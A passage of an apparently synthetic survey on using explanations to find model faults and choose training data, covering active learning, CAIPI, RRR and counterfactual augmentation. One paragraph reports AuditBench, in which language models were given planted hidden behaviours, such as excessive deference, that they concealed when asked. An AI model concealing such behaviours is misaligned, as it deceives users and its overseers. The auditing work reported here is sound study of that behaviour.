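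*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, a system that can create inputs a dataset lacks. A language model suggests what an image classifier relies on, then generates or edits pictures to test that suggestion. Before accepting an answer, it makes new pictures with and without the suspected feature and starts again if the classifier's scores do not differ as predicted. It usually stops after two to four rounds.

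The researchers tested SAIA on 130 models with planted preferences, and its answers improved with repeated checking. These preferences were cleaner than most learned shortcuts, because the researchers made them by reducing an existing detector's score whenever a chosen feature was absent. SAIA also found that a version of CLIP recognised teachers partly by classroom backgrounds, and that an object detector for self-driving cars relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. A system like SAIA could generate an image of a cow on sand even if the training and test sets had none. Real photographs would still be needed to confirm the classifier's result, since it may respond to peculiarities of generated images.

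Repeated questioning also worked well in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a test using 56 language models with hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, that they did not disclose when asked. The most effective tools used other language models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, so a high detection rate for behaviours planted one way may not hold for those planted another way.

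These systems make searching for unsuspected faults more practical, mainly because they can propose and test many ideas with little effort. Only the audio system depends on explanations of individual predictions, so the other results provide little evidence about whether such explanations help.

### Why finding nothing is weak evidence

Ruling out faults has not become much easier. *UNMASK* tested 95 candidate patterns in one part of a human-preference dataset and found none that were significant. Ravuru and Srivastava say they cannot tell whether that part has no surface patterns or has some that their rules cannot express. Their system also cannot detect shortcuts based on style or topic.

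People may be too reassured by an explanation that shows no fault. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed 83 people a model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It predicted failure for every Black man and success for everyone else. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had made the model. A second group also saw the model's accuracy, and a third saw all of this plus charts and similar candidates.

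All this information was correct, but none of it showed how the model made its predictions. People in the third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in the other groups. Nobody worked out the full rule. The researchers deliberately left out feature importance, which would have revealed the rule, so the study shows the effect of irrelevant detail but does not test explainers in general.

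A developer can test how well reviewers find faults by planting some in copies of the training data, refitting the model, and asking colleagues who don't know what was planted to look for problems. If they find 4 of 10 planted tags, a review of the real model that finds no tag is only weak evidence that there is none. The result would also be little evidence of whether reviewers would notice blur, or the absence of a kind of patient that nobody thought to leave out of the copies.

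## How can explanations choose the data that improve a deployed model?

Repairing a fault in a deployed model often means labelling more examples and retraining. The model may receive millions of inputs, but annotators may have time to label only a few hundred or a few thousand. Explanations can help a developer choose which inputs to label.

### Explain, collect, label, retrain

Nguyen and Ghose (2023), in *Are Good Explainers Secretly Human-in-the-Loop Active Learners?*, describe a loop with seven steps:

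1. A developer trains a classifier on labelled examples and deploys it.
2. Users send it new inputs, which have no labels.
3. The developer draws a random sample of these inputs and runs an explainer on the predictions.
4. The developer looks for explanations that suggest the model is behaving oddly.
5. The developer searches the other new inputs for similar cases.
6. Annotators label the cases found.
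7. The developer retrains the model on the old and new examples together, deploys it and starts again.

In one example, a classifier labels two restaurant reviews as positive. The first says "I love the food here!" The second is sarcastic, giving one star and adding "that's how much I like the food here". If the explainer highlights "like" in the second review, the developer may suspect that the model misses sarcasm and look for more sarcastic reviews.

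The loop goes from this suspicion to collecting data without checking the existing training data. If the training set already includes hundreds of sarcastic reviews, the model may need a better way of representing word order rather than more examples. Counting the sarcastic reviews in a sample of the training set would test this cheaply before paying annotators.

In the earlier *Explain to Fix* (2018), Gudovskiy, Hodgkinson and colleagues explained an object detector's mistakes and found that it often missed objects because of unfamiliar background textures or nearby objects of another class. They proposed using such explanations to pick missing training images from a large database, or to generate them, but did not test this.

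### Why the loop is a form of active learning

In active learning, a model helps choose the examples that annotators label. The developer first trains the model on a small labelled set, and a query strategy then picks a batch from the unlabelled pool. Annotators label the batch, the developer retrains the model, and the process repeats until the labelling budget runs out.

Many query strategies pick the inputs the model is least certain about. Entropy sampling ranks inputs by −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k. With two classes, this is highest when both have a probability of 50%. Margin sampling picks the inputs with the smallest difference between the probabilities of the two most likely classes.

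A query strategy takes the current model and an unlabelled pool, and returns inputs to label. Nguyen and Ghose point out that steps 3 to 5 of their loop do this, with a person's judgement as part of the strategy. The loop should therefore be tested like any other query strategy, by checking whether the model improves more than it would with the same number of labels chosen another way. The obvious comparison is with random selection, which needs neither an explainer nor a developer's time.

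### The person as a formula

Testing the loop with real developers would be slow and expensive, so Nguyen and Ghose replace the developer with a formula that finds pairs of inputs with similar explanations but different predictions. They reason that the model needs more examples to tell such inputs apart.

Each input i in the explained sample has a vector x′ᵢ in terms a person can read, such as which words a review contains, and a vector of attributions qᵢ. The formula uses three quantities:

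- The similarity of two explanations is Aᵢⱼ = (qᵢ ⊙ x′ᵢ) · (qⱼ ⊙ x′ⱼ), where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.
- Bᵢⱼ is 1 if the model predicts different classes for inputs i and j, and 0 if it predicts the same class.
- The weight of input i is Cᵢ = Σⱼ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ.

In their example, the sample has three inputs:

| Pair | Similarity of explanations (A) | Different predictions? (B) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
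| 1 and 2 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

Adding up the products for each input gives C = (1.5, 0.7, 0.8). Input 1 has the largest weight because it conflicts with both of the others.

The formula then scores every unlabelled input x′ by its similarity to the three sampled inputs, multiplied by their weights. The paper writes this as a chain of matrix products, but it simplifies to one dot product:

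score(x′) = x′ · (C₁x′₁ + C₂x′₂ + C₃x′₃).

The three example vectors are (0.7, 0.2), (0.34, 1.15) and (−0.1, 3), so the sum in brackets is

1.5 × (0.7, 0.2) + 0.7 × (0.34, 1.15) + 0.8 × (−0.1, 3) = (1.208, 3.505).

A candidate (1, 0) therefore scores 1.208, and a candidate (0, 1) scores 3.505. Annotators label the candidates with the highest scores.

### What the formula favours

A dot product grows with the length of the vectors. The candidate (0, 2) scores 7.01, twice as much as (0, 1), although it points in the same direction. If the vectors record which words are present, long reviews have an advantage over short ones.

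Differences in vector length can reverse the order set by the weights. Input 1 has almost twice the weight of input 3, but an exact copy of input 1 would score 1.55 and an exact copy of input 3 would score 10.39, because input 3's vector is about four times as long. Scaling all the vectors to the same length would remove most of this effect, bringing the scores of (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1.61 and 1.88.

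The formula also has no term for diversity, so 200 near-copies of the best candidate can fill a whole batch, and annotators will label almost the same review 200 times. Mondal and Ganguly (2020) partly address this in *ALEX*, an earlier query strategy that favours inputs whose explanations rely on a different part of the data from those seen so far, and they report encouraging first results. Rasouli and Yu, in *Explainable Debugger for Black-box Machine Learning Models*, start from a misclassified example and find the training examples with the most similar attributions. They then pick a varied set of these to show the developer, but leave practical tests of the method to future work.

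Explanations affect only the weights. The search for similar cases compares the inputs themselves, so the explainer runs on a few hundred sampled inputs rather than millions. However, the search may return reviews that use similar words but that the model already handles well.

The formula differs even more from a person in how it treats the two restaurant reviews. The classifier predicts "positive" for both, so B is 0 and the pair adds nothing to either review's weight. A developer who understands the sarcastic review notices that its prediction is wrong. The formula cannot detect sarcasm, though the review can still gain weight if its explanation resembles that of a review classified as negative. Nguyen and Ghose suggest variants that compare explanations with the true labels, but these would identify such pairs only after someone had labelled the reviews.

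### A promising result on one dataset

Nguyen and Ghose tested the formula on SST-5, a collection of film-review sentences labelled with one of five levels of sentiment. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which separates classes with flat boundaries, and the explainer was a version of SHAP. They started with 100 labelled sentences, added batches of 200 from a pool of 2,900, and measured performance on 2,000 other sentences. From the first few batches onwards, the explanation-based rule scored higher, averaged over four runs, than entropy sampling, margin sampling and random selection. Entropy and margin sampling were not significantly better than random selection.

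The results come from one small dataset and a simulated person, and the researchers call them initial. They also tuned two settings that limit how often SHAP runs the model. If different settings selected different batches, a real project would have to pay to label all those batches to compare the settings.

The test also provides little evidence about coverage gaps, because the starting set and the pool came from the same collection. Any kind of sentence missing from the first 100 was missing by chance. In deployment, the pool may contain kinds of input that the original source never supplied.

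### How often do query strategies beat random selection?

The following year, the same two researchers published *On the Fragility of Active Learners for Text Classification* (Ghose and Nguyen, 2024), a much larger and more discouraging study of standard query strategies. They tested 350 configurations, combining five datasets, seven kinds of classifier, five strategies (including random selection) and two batch sizes. They ran each configuration three times, up to 5,000 labels. The table shows how often each strategy did worse than random selection with the same number of labels, and the average relative change in F1 score.

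| Strategy | What it picks | Worse than random | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | Inputs whose two most likely classes are closest | 38.45% | −0.25% |
| REAL | Inputs whose prediction differs from the majority in their cluster | 43.10% | −0.34% |
| Contrastive | Inputs whose predicted probabilities differ from those of similar inputs | 55.60% | −1.07% |
| Discriminative | Inputs least like the labelled data | 70.12% | −1.29% |
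| All four | | 51.82% | −0.74% |

Results were better with RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that the researchers retrained on the labelled texts in every round, than with the other classifiers, which used fixed text representations. With RoBERTa, the strategies did worse than random selection only 7.71% of the time, although the average gain was still only about 1%. The choice of classifier affected the gain more than the choice of strategy. More labels made losses less likely, but mainly because all the strategies converged on the same performance.

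The study did not include the explanation-based rule, so it can't confirm or refute the 2023 result. However, Ghose and Nguyen describe the contrastive strategy as similar to that rule, since both look for similar inputs with conflicting predictions, and the contrastive strategy did worse than random selection more often than not. Their seven classifiers also included the combination from the 2023 test, a linear support vector machine with the same text representation. With that combination, standard strategies did worse than random selection 61.57% of the time. Outperforming them in that setting is therefore fairly weak evidence for the explanation-based rule, and the 2023 comparison with random selection is more informative.

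Active learning helps in some cases. *TRACE*, a benchmark for coordination between people and AI controllers, includes a test in which annotators identify what went wrong in recorded failures. *TRACE* (2026) reports that a classifier reached the same score with 300 labelled records chosen by uncertainty sampling as with 400 chosen at random. The advantage disappeared as the number of labels grew.

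### When the labelled data omit a whole group

Average scores are a poor measure of whether a strategy finds a coverage gap. In *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Silcock and Löwe (2026) measured this directly by leaving known groups out of the starting data. Their classifier had to find hate speech against religious groups in a collection of social media comments, 1.34% of which contained it. The 50 hateful comments in the starting set all targeted Muslims. Each strategy then chose 1,000 more comments to label, and the researchers measured how much hate speech against other religions the final classifier found in the test data. The results are averages over 25 runs.

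| Strategy | Hate speech found, other religions | Hate speech found, Muslims | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least confidence (most uncertain) | 2% | 10% | 0.06 |
| Random | 17% | 49% | 0.13 |
| Core-Set (spread over the pool) | 16% | 30% | 0.10 |
| Discriminative | 55% | 53% | 0.16 |

Uncertainty sampling did worst because the classifier classified hate speech against other religions as harmless with high confidence, so the method rarely selected it for labelling. Similarly, a model that distinguishes cows from camels only by background would classify a cow on sand as a camel with high confidence, so uncertainty sampling would skip the photographs needed to correct it.

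Discriminative active learning trains a second classifier to distinguish labelled from unlabelled inputs, then picks the inputs that look most unlike the labelled ones. Of the 101 hateful comments it chose, 94 targeted groups missing from the starting set. This strategy had the worst average result in the 2024 study, which measured overall performance. The two findings are compatible because choosing unfamiliar inputs may find a missing group but add few examples that help with common cases.

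Random selection found less than a third as much hate speech against the omitted groups as discriminative active learning did, but its F1 was not significantly lower than the best strategy's, so F1 alone would have hidden most of the difference. How the strategies compare also depends on the task. In a similar test on news articles, the starting set contained world news but no sport. Every active learning strategy produced a classifier that found 86–91% of the sports articles, compared with 56% for random selection. When Zhang and colleagues looked for one group of errors among toxic comments, uncertainty strategies needed fewer labels than discriminative active learning did.

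A developer who reviews explanations would also see cases where the model is confident, because step 3 of the loop draws inputs at random. But hate speech against the omitted groups made up only about 0.76% of the training comments. A random sample of 200 would contain one or two such comments on average, and about one sample in five would contain none. When the relevant comments are this rare, the developer could choose inputs with a discriminative strategy and then explain the model's predictions on them.

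### Choosing images by where the model looks

Some newer query strategies use explanations to catch confident predictions that rest on the wrong evidence. Uddin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Select Like Humans*, score each medical image x by

λ × entropy + (1 − λ) × D(x), where D(x) = 1 − 2|G ∩ M| / (|G| + |M|).

G is the Grad-CAM heat map and M is the region that a radiologist marked as relevant. D is 0 if the two match perfectly and 1 if they do not overlap. The experiments started with 150 images and added 60 in each of seven rounds, for a total of 570. Each dataset has three classes.

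| Dataset | Accuracy at the start | After random selection | After explanation-based selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours (MRI) | 45.10% | 58.01% | 77.22% |
| Chest X-rays, three kinds of finding | 34.57% | 45.49% | 52.37% |
| Chest X-rays, signs of COVID-19 | 30.32% | 38.28% | 52.66% |

These gains are large, but the method needs the marked region for every image in the pool before it can choose any. A radiologist who has outlined a tumour has already done much of the labelling. *Expert-Guided Explainable Few-Shot Learning with Active Sample Selection for Medical Image Analysis* (Wang, Uddin and Santosh, 2026), another paper from the same group, therefore recommends the method for choosing training images from collections that already have such marks. This could reduce training costs, but a hospital would still have to label its own new X-rays.

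The evidence has other weaknesses. Uddin and colleagues tried λ from 0.3 to 0.9, so they did not test uncertainty alone (λ = 1). Wang and colleagues report the same accuracies as Uddin and colleagues for random selection on all three datasets, and for explanation-based selection on both X-ray datasets, but say they used 680 images rather than 570. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to match to two decimal places, so the two papers should not count as independent confirmations.

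### Correcting the explanations

A developer may be able to repair a model without new examples by specifying which evidence it should ignore. In explanatory interactive learning, the model shows a person an input, its prediction and an explanation, and the person can correct either the label or the explanation. *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* (2020) describes the first half of this exchange as ordinary active learning plus a local explanation of each query. Some systems implement only this first half. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020), for example, annotators see which features affected a prediction of someone's income, but the system still uses entropy to choose the next case.

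*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) introduced CAIPI, a method that turns corrections to a model's explanations into training data. A person marks the features in an explanation that should not matter. CAIPI then makes several copies of the input with those features changed, keeps the label, and adds the copies to the training data. For an image of a cow on grass, it would alter the grass and still label each copy "cow".

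Another method, called "right for the right reasons" (RRR), changes the training loss instead. It adds a penalty

λ₁ Σ A_d (∂ Σₖ log ŷₖ / ∂x_d)²,

where A_d is 1 for each pixel or feature d that a person has marked as irrelevant and 0 for the others, and ŷₖ is the predicted probability of class k. The penalty is large if a small change in the irrelevant features would change the predictions.

The four cow and camel models show how this could help when photographs are missing. Suppose a person marks the background as irrelevant. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table uses the squared gradient of the model's output with respect to the background, rather than the squared gradient of the log probabilities.

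| Model | Penalty for a cow on grass | Penalty for a camel on sand |
|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 0 | 0 |
| Background only | 1 | 1 |
| Cow's shape and grass | 1 | 0 |
| Cow's shape or grass | 0 | 1 |

All four models fit the original photographs perfectly, but only the shape model avoids the penalty on both the cow and the camel photographs. The correction therefore favours the right model without any photographs of cows on sand. If the person corrects only the cow photographs, the model that treats either a cow's shape or grass as evidence of a cow also avoids the penalty, and it will still label a camel on grass as a cow.

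### Better explanations, similar accuracy

Results on real photographs are less clear. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) tested CAIPI, RRR and a combination of the two on a classifier that labelled people in photographs as male or female. Instead of human corrections, they used outlines of the people to mark everything outside them as irrelevant.

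The uncorrected classifier was 74.58% accurate. Of 22 corrected versions, 18 had heat maps that overlapped better with the person, but only two were more accurate. The best, a version of CAIPI, reached 75.42%, a difference of about two images in a test set of 257. The version whose heat maps overlapped best with the person was only 66.10% accurate.

The correction may have worked despite the lower accuracy. The test photographs came from the same source as the training photographs, and removing a misleading pattern can lower the score on such a test, as with the asthma curve. Only photographs in which the usual association does not hold could show whether the correction worked.

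The heat maps are weak evidence too, because RRR trains the model to produce explanations that avoid the marked regions. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) uses a stronger test than inspecting heat maps. It measures accuracy on extra test sets built to follow the same classification rules as the training data. Models trained with explanations almost always did best.

Corrections can also make better use of a small dataset. Wang and colleagues trained models to focus on regions that radiologists had marked, and compared them with models trained on the same images without this guidance. With five examples per class for each comparison, the guidance raised accuracy from 56.21% to 76.12% on the X-rays with three kinds of finding, from 51.00% to 62.08% on the COVID-19 X-rays, and from 89.21% to 92.05% on the brain scans. With one example per class, it slightly reduced accuracy on both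 X-ray datasets.

### Counterexamples without a person

SS-CA, short for subset-selected counterfactual augmentation, makes altered images automatically. As Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, describe it, the method works on a photograph of a goose as follows:

1. It picks another class that the model considers likely, such as a coot.
2. It searches for the image regions whose removal does most to move the prediction from "goose" to "coot".
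3. It weakens those regions by filling them with a mixture of blurred content, coarse detail and average colour.
4. It keeps the altered image only if the model becomes less sure of "goose" but still chooses it.
5. It adds the image to the training data with the label "goose".

The aim is to make the model use the rest of the evidence, such as the wings if it had relied on the head. The researchers tested this on ImageNet-1k and on two collections showing the same kinds of object, one in artistic renditions and the other in sketches.

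| Model | ImageNet-1k | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ordinary training | 71.44% | 31.63% | 33.94% |
| CLIP, SS-CA | 77.14% | 49.67% | 38.02% |
| ResNet-101, ordinary training | 79.01% | 36.79% | 25.72% |
| ResNet-101, SS-CA | 78.93% | 38.42% | 26.78% |

Of the 18 points that CLIP gained on renditions, about 3 came from choosing regions with the new explainer and the other 15 from the special filling. Chen and colleagues did not apply the same filling to randomly chosen regions, so some of the gain may come from training on partly blurred images of any kind. The quality of the explanation also mattered. When Grad-CAM chose the regions to remove, CLIP's accuracy on a smaller version of ImageNet fell slightly, from 89.50% to 89.14%. Training with SS-CA took 1.54 times as long as ordinary training.

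SS-CA cannot distinguish misleading evidence from valid evidence. It might blur the grass behind a cow or the cow's head, depending on which the model uses. It also discards altered images that the model misclassifies, which may include the most useful ones when the model relies entirely on grass. Because it only blurs what is already in the picture, it never produces an image of a cow on sand.

### When is new data the better repair?

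None of these experiments compared corrections or generated examples with new data obtained on the same budget, so the choice among them depends mostly on what the developer already knows.

| Repair | When it is likely to beat new data | When new data are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting explanations | A person knows that a feature should never matter, and examples without it are rare or expensive | Nobody knows how the relevant features relate to the label in the missing cases |
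| Generated counterexamples | An edit can weaken or change the feature without changing the correct label | The missing cases differ in ways an edit cannot reproduce |

Either repair is suitable for a hospital tag on an X-ray, because radiologists know that the tag gives no information about the patient's lungs, and a program can cover it without changing the diagnosis. Collecting X-rays from another hospital would take longer and might introduce a different tag.

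If the hospital's training data include only 20 patients aged 65 or over who take more than five medicines, someone has to collect real outcomes for more such patients. Making the model ignore a feature will not reveal how often these patients return. The hospital also cannot create realistic records by editing those of younger patients, because it does not know what outcomes to attach to them. Concept shift also requires new outcomes, because altered copies of old examples would keep their outdated labels.

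### Comparing the new model with a random-sampling control

A model retrained on more data usually improves a little, however the new examples were chosen. To find out whether the explanations helped, the developer needs to compare the model with a control retrained on an equal number of randomly chosen examples. If the hospital can afford 600 new labels, it could use explanations to choose 300 examples and pick the other 300 at random, then train one model on each set together with the original data. The final model can be trained on both sets, so the control wastes no labels.

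One control run is not enough. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) treats repeated random baselines as the minimum standard, and cites evidence that reported results for random selection vary by as much as 13% between studies with the same dataset and settings. The hospital could draw several random sets of 200 from its 300 random examples and compare them with similar draws from the other 300. The paper also recommends reporting the number of labels a strategy needs as a fraction of the number random selection needs, which would be 0.75 for the failure records in *TRACE*.

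### Testing on data the explainer did not choose

The examples that an explainer selects are useful for training but make a misleading test set, because they over-represent cases that trigger the model's known faults. Suppose that, as before, 20% of deployment photographs show a cow or camel on the other animal's usual background, compared with 80% of the photographs selected with explanations. The table compares the model from the earlier cow and camel test with two hypothetical retrained models.

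| Model | Usual backgrounds | Swapped backgrounds | Selected photographs | Random deployment photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 97% | 50% | 59.4% | 87.6% |
| Retrained model A | 95% | 90% | 91% | 94% |
| Retrained model B | 85% | 90% | 89% | 86% |

On the selected photographs, both new models seem to gain about 30 percentage points. In use, model A gains 6.4 points and model B loses 1.6, because it has become worse at the common cases.

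Reweighting the selected photographs would not reliably fix this. Silcock and Löwe note that the usual statistical corrections require every document to have a known, positive chance of being labelled, and a rule that always takes the highest-scoring inputs gives most other inputs no chance. The developer should therefore set aside a random sample of deployment inputs before running the explainer, label it and use it only for testing. If the group of interest is rare, the developer also needs a separate test set for that group, since a random sample may contain too few examples to measure the group's error rate.

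### Explaining the retrained model

Retraining changes what a model relies on, so the old explanations no longer describe it. Rasouli and Yu therefore recompute the attributions after every round. The developer should also draw a new sample of inputs to explain, because explanations for the newly labelled photographs may look correct even if the model has learned only the particular beaches in them.

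If the developer used an explainer to choose or correct the training data, testing the model with another method is more informative than looking at the same kind of heat map again. For the cows, the developer could swap the backgrounds in new photographs and count how many predictions change. For the restaurant reviews, the developer could write pairs that use the same words, one sincere and one sarcastic, and check whether the model now distinguishes them.
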